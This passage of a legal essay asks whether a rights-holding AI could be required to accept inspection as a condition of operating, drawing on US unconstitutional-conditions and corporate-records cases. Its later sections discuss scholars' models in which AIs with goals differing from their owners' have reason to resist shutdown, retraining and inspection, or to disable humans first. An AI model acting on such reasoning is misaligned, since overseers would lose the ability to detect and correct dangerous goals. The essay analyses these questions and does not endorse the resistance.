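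The argument was less successful in the US Supreme Court's *Western Union Telegraph Company v. Kansas* (1910). Kansas demanded $20,100 for permission to carry telegrams within the state. It calculated the fee from the company's whole capital of $100 million, which represented lines throughout the United States, in Canada and under the oceans. Western Union refused to pay and continued operating, so Kansas sued to stop its local business.

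The majority held that Kansas was in effect taxing interstate business and property outside its borders, which the Constitution forbids. The state could not get around that limit by making the payment a condition of doing local business. Western Union did not have to accept the condition, just as it would not have to give up its right to due process or equal protection.

Justice Edward White agreed for a narrower reason. The company had been in Kansas for decades, with between 800 and 900 offices there. If it rejected the condition, property it had built for local business would become worthless. "What possible election can there be?" he asked. He did not need to decide what Kansas could demand from a newcomer. By his reasoning, an AI that already had customers and contracts when the permit law took effect would have a stronger claim than one that had not yet started operating.

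Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, as he later did in *Frost*, the fruit haulers' case. He wrote that "the consequence is the measure of the condition," meaning that a condition cannot be unconstitutional if refusing it leads only to something the state could have done anyway. He also thought that whatever the company acquired in Kansas still depended on the state's will.

To use Holmes's argument against an AI, the government would first have to show that it could stop the AI from running for any reason. It can do so today, subject to the rights of the AI's owner. That power would be much less certain if the Court had recognized the AI as a rights-holder. If the AI were also a "person" under the Due Process Clause, which protects life and liberty as well as property, the government might need a good reason and a fair procedure to shut it down.

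The US Supreme Court's *Terral v. Burke Construction Company* (1922) is more directly about waivers. Arkansas revoked the license of any company that took a case to federal court without the other side's consent, and fined it at least $1,000 for each day it kept operating. Burke Construction, a Missouri company, had filed one lawsuit in federal court and moved another to federal court. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that a state may not require a company to waive its right to use the federal courts, or revoke its license for using that right, "whether waived in advance or not". The decision overruled the Kentucky insurance case.

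*Terral* suggests that an AI could challenge an inspection in federal court even if it had signed a promise not to, and that a state could not cancel its permit for doing so. The decision is less helpful on whether a state could require the inspection, because Arkansas's law burdened the companies' right to use federal courts, whatever the lawsuit was about, while an AI that agrees to a reasonable search gives up no constitutional right.

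*Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway* (2023) also supports the government. The Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, a Pennsylvania law under which out-of-state companies that register to do business consent to being sued there on any claim. The case concerned where a company can be sued rather than searches, but it shows that the Court will sometimes enforce consent that a state requires as a condition of operating.

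### What power over company books survived

Companies had to let the government inspect their records even while they were winning cases like *Western Union*. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an officer of the MacAndrews & Forbes Company refused to give company documents to a federal grand jury investigating antitrust violations. The US Supreme Court said that individuals have rights older than the state, whereas a corporation is "a creature of the State". Because the state grants a corporation special privileges, the legislature has a "reserved right" to investigate whether the corporation has abused them.

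But the Court also said that a corporation "waives no constitutional immunities appropriate to such body" by organizing. It found the grand jury's demand unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The demand covered every agreement and letter between the company and six others since the company's founding, plus letters from more than a dozen others. Handing over all of this could have stopped the company's business. The officer still lost, because the defect in the demand did not invalidate the order to hold him.

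In 1909, the US Supreme Court let Arkansas demand the books of companies doing business there, even if they kept the books in another state. An AI working in Arkansas might likewise be unable to avoid a demand for its business records by storing them elsewhere.

In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), a company president refused to hand over books of copied letters because they might incriminate him. The US Supreme Court ruled that by taking custody of company records he had "accepted the incident obligation to permit inspection". The demand still had to be specific and limited, and the trial judge had suggested that the president could remove his personal letters. The Court applied the same principle to records that businesses must keep by law, such as druggists' records of liquor sales.

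An AI that ran a company's accounts would be in much the same position as that president, and would probably have to produce them. Congress could also require the AI to keep a log of its transactions for inspectors. These precedents support access to an AI's records better than they support examining its weights, because the weights are part of the AI itself rather than records it keeps.

The AI's lawyers could also argue that a state creates a corporation by chartering it, whereas engineers create an AI and the government at most gives it legal status. In *Hale*, Justice David Brewer argued in dissent that only the government that chartered a corporation could supervise its internal affairs. But the majority let federal authorities investigate a New Jersey company because it engaged in interstate commerce. In 1946 the US Supreme Court confirmed that Congress has wide power to investigate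 corporations whose activities affect interstate commerce. A federal agency could therefore claim authority over an AI's business even though the government did not create the AI.

The government could argue that an AI has a weaker claim to protection than a corporation. The *Hale* majority protected corporations partly because each is an "association of individuals under an assumed name", and an AI has no members. Justice John Marshall Harlan would have denied corporations Fourth Amendment protection altogether, because they are not part of "the people". In the permit example, the Supreme Court has already rejected that view for AI, but it might still have given AI systems weaker protection than human beings.

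### A legal status with inspection built in

Congress could try to prevent the dispute by giving AIs a limited legal status from the start. A registered AI could own property, make contracts and sue, but the same statute would require it to undergo monthly inspection. The government would argue that such an AI never had a right to refuse inspection, so it gives up nothing by registering.

That argument is sound if the AI's protection against searches comes only from the statute, because the unconstitutional conditions doctrine would not then apply. Congress could protect registered AIs from surprise searches, leave them open to scheduled ones, and narrow the protection later.

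The argument is much weaker if the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution itself protects the AI. In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), a federal law protected a civil servant from dismissal without good cause but did not give him a full hearing beforehand. Three justices thought he had to take "the bitter with the sweet", accepting the job protection with its limits. The other six rejected that reasoning, although two of them voted against him because they considered the procedure adequate.

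In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), the Court rejected the three justices' approach. James Loudermill, a school security guard in Ohio, had said on his job application that he had no felony convictions. When his employer discovered a conviction for grand larceny, it dismissed him without giving him a chance to respond. Ohio law allowed dismissal only for cause. The Court held that a state does not have to create such a right to a job, but once it does, the Constitution determines the minimum procedure for taking the job away.

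If an AI counted as a person under the Due Process Clause, *Loudermill* would probably entitle it to notice and a chance to respond before it lost a permit that officials could revoke only for cause. The ruling's reasoning also suggests that a legislature that creates a legal status cannot decide which constitutional safeguards come with it, although the ruling does not itself prohibit inspections.

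The government could answer that Loudermill was a person before Ohio hired him, while an AI might owe its legal existence to the statute. *Hale* is a good response, because corporations also owe their legal existence to statutes and still have Fourth Amendment protection. But under *Hale*, the government also has a reserved power to inspect them. A built-in inspection term would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld if it resembled the limited demands courts allow for company books, but one that let officials inspect everything at any time would probably fail.

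If the Constitution protected even unregistered AIs, any AI could avoid the limited status by declining to register, and it would keep its full right to object to inspection. The government could pressure it only by preventing it from running, which would again raise the question of whether permission to operate can be conditioned on giving up that right.

### For whose benefit would the AI have rights?

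A court or legislature might accept more or less inspection of an AI depending on why it had given the AI rights. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether one could claim constitutional rights for its own sake. Solum thought there would be very good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right ways and cognitive science confirmed that the processes behind its behavior were similar to those in human minds. He was not writing about inspection conditions, but his test implies that someone would have to examine an AI's workings before recognizing it as a person. If an AI were recognized because it resembled human minds, further inspection would look more like an intrusion on a person.

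Salib and Goldstein would give AIs rights in order to protect people. They model a conflict between humans and capable AIs whose goals differ from their owners'. An owner has reason to shut down or reprogram such an AI, and the AI has reason to resist, so each does best by disabling the other first. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries would let the two sides trade repeatedly, until the value of future trade outweighed the gains from attacking. They point out that corporations already have these rights.

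They doubt that purely protective rights, such as a right against arbitrary shutdown, would prevent conflict, because people could not credibly promise to respect such rights as AIs became more capable, and any gain for one side would be a loss for the other. A right against searches seems to be protective in the same way, so their safety argument gives it little support.

The same argument could help make inspection work, though this too is an inference. Salib and Goldstein think AIs need private rights before the law can impose enforceable duties on them, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose by disobeying. An AI with property and contracts would have something to lose by violating an inspection rule. It could also trade access to its internals for computing power. If it could refuse the deal and keep running, its agreement would be much better evidence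 of a free choice than a signature on a permit.

If officials inspect the AI and find that its goals differ from its developer's, the developer may replace or retrain it, so the AI has the same reason to resist inspection as to resist shutdown. Under *Turley*, a state can promise not to use testimony in a prosecution. A similar promise by the agency not to use its findings to replace or retrain the AI would defeat the purpose of an inspection intended to find dangerous goals and correct them.

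In *Is There a Tension between AI Safety and AI Welfare?*, Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) find a moderately strong tension between the two aims and call for more work on measures that serve both. Some safety measures, including surveillance and alteration, would raise ethical questions if used on humans or other animals. An inspection permit would combine surveillance with a threat of shutdown, so by their reasoning it would need a strong justification if AIs had interests of their own.

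*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews evidence of welfare-like states in language models. It argues that safety researchers should not leave welfare to ethicists, because these states matter for safety even while questions of sentience remain open. If that is right, an agency would have a safety reason to check whether frequent inspections were changing how a model behaved.

The conflict would disappear if AIs wanted what people wanted, including inspection. In an interview for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez told Long that building AIs without this conflict sounded "pretty magical". Long replied that he was not predicting that outcome. A legislature would therefore be unwise to assume that AIs would always welcome inspection.

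### Is the AI more like a probationer or a licensed company?

| | Probationer | Licensed company | AI with an inspection permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for supervision | Criminal conviction | Hazards of the trade | Possible danger, perhaps without any misconduct |
| Cost of refusal | Possible imprisonment | Possible loss of the license | Possibly not running at all |
| What officials examine | Home, belongings and body | Premises, products and records | Records and the AI's own workings |

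If the government wanted broad, continuing access, it would press the comparison with probation. It could argue that supervision lets an AI operate when it would otherwise be kept switched off, as probation lets an offender live outside prison. The AI's lawyers would answer that the AI has not been convicted of a crime. Under *Scott*, the government would then need evidence of danger, and a general suspicion of AI might not be enough.

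The AI's lawyers would compare it to a licensed company, because inspections of companies usually have a defined purpose and limits on inspectors' discretion. The government could also accept that comparison, since companies have weaker protection against searches than individuals do. A company is the better comparison for an AI's business records.

Neither comparison fits an examination of the AI's own workings. The regular medical examinations that airline pilots must pass to fly may be a closer one. The examiner checks whether pilots are fit for the job and does not search everything they own or think. An AI permit could similarly require an independent examiner to test for specified dangerous abilities or goals and report only those results to the agency.

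But a pilot who refuses the examination can take a job on the ground. An AI would have a comparable choice only if it could refuse inspection and still run on low-risk tasks, perhaps without access to the internet. A permit system with that option would put less pressure on the AI to agree, though its developer could still train it to choose inspection.
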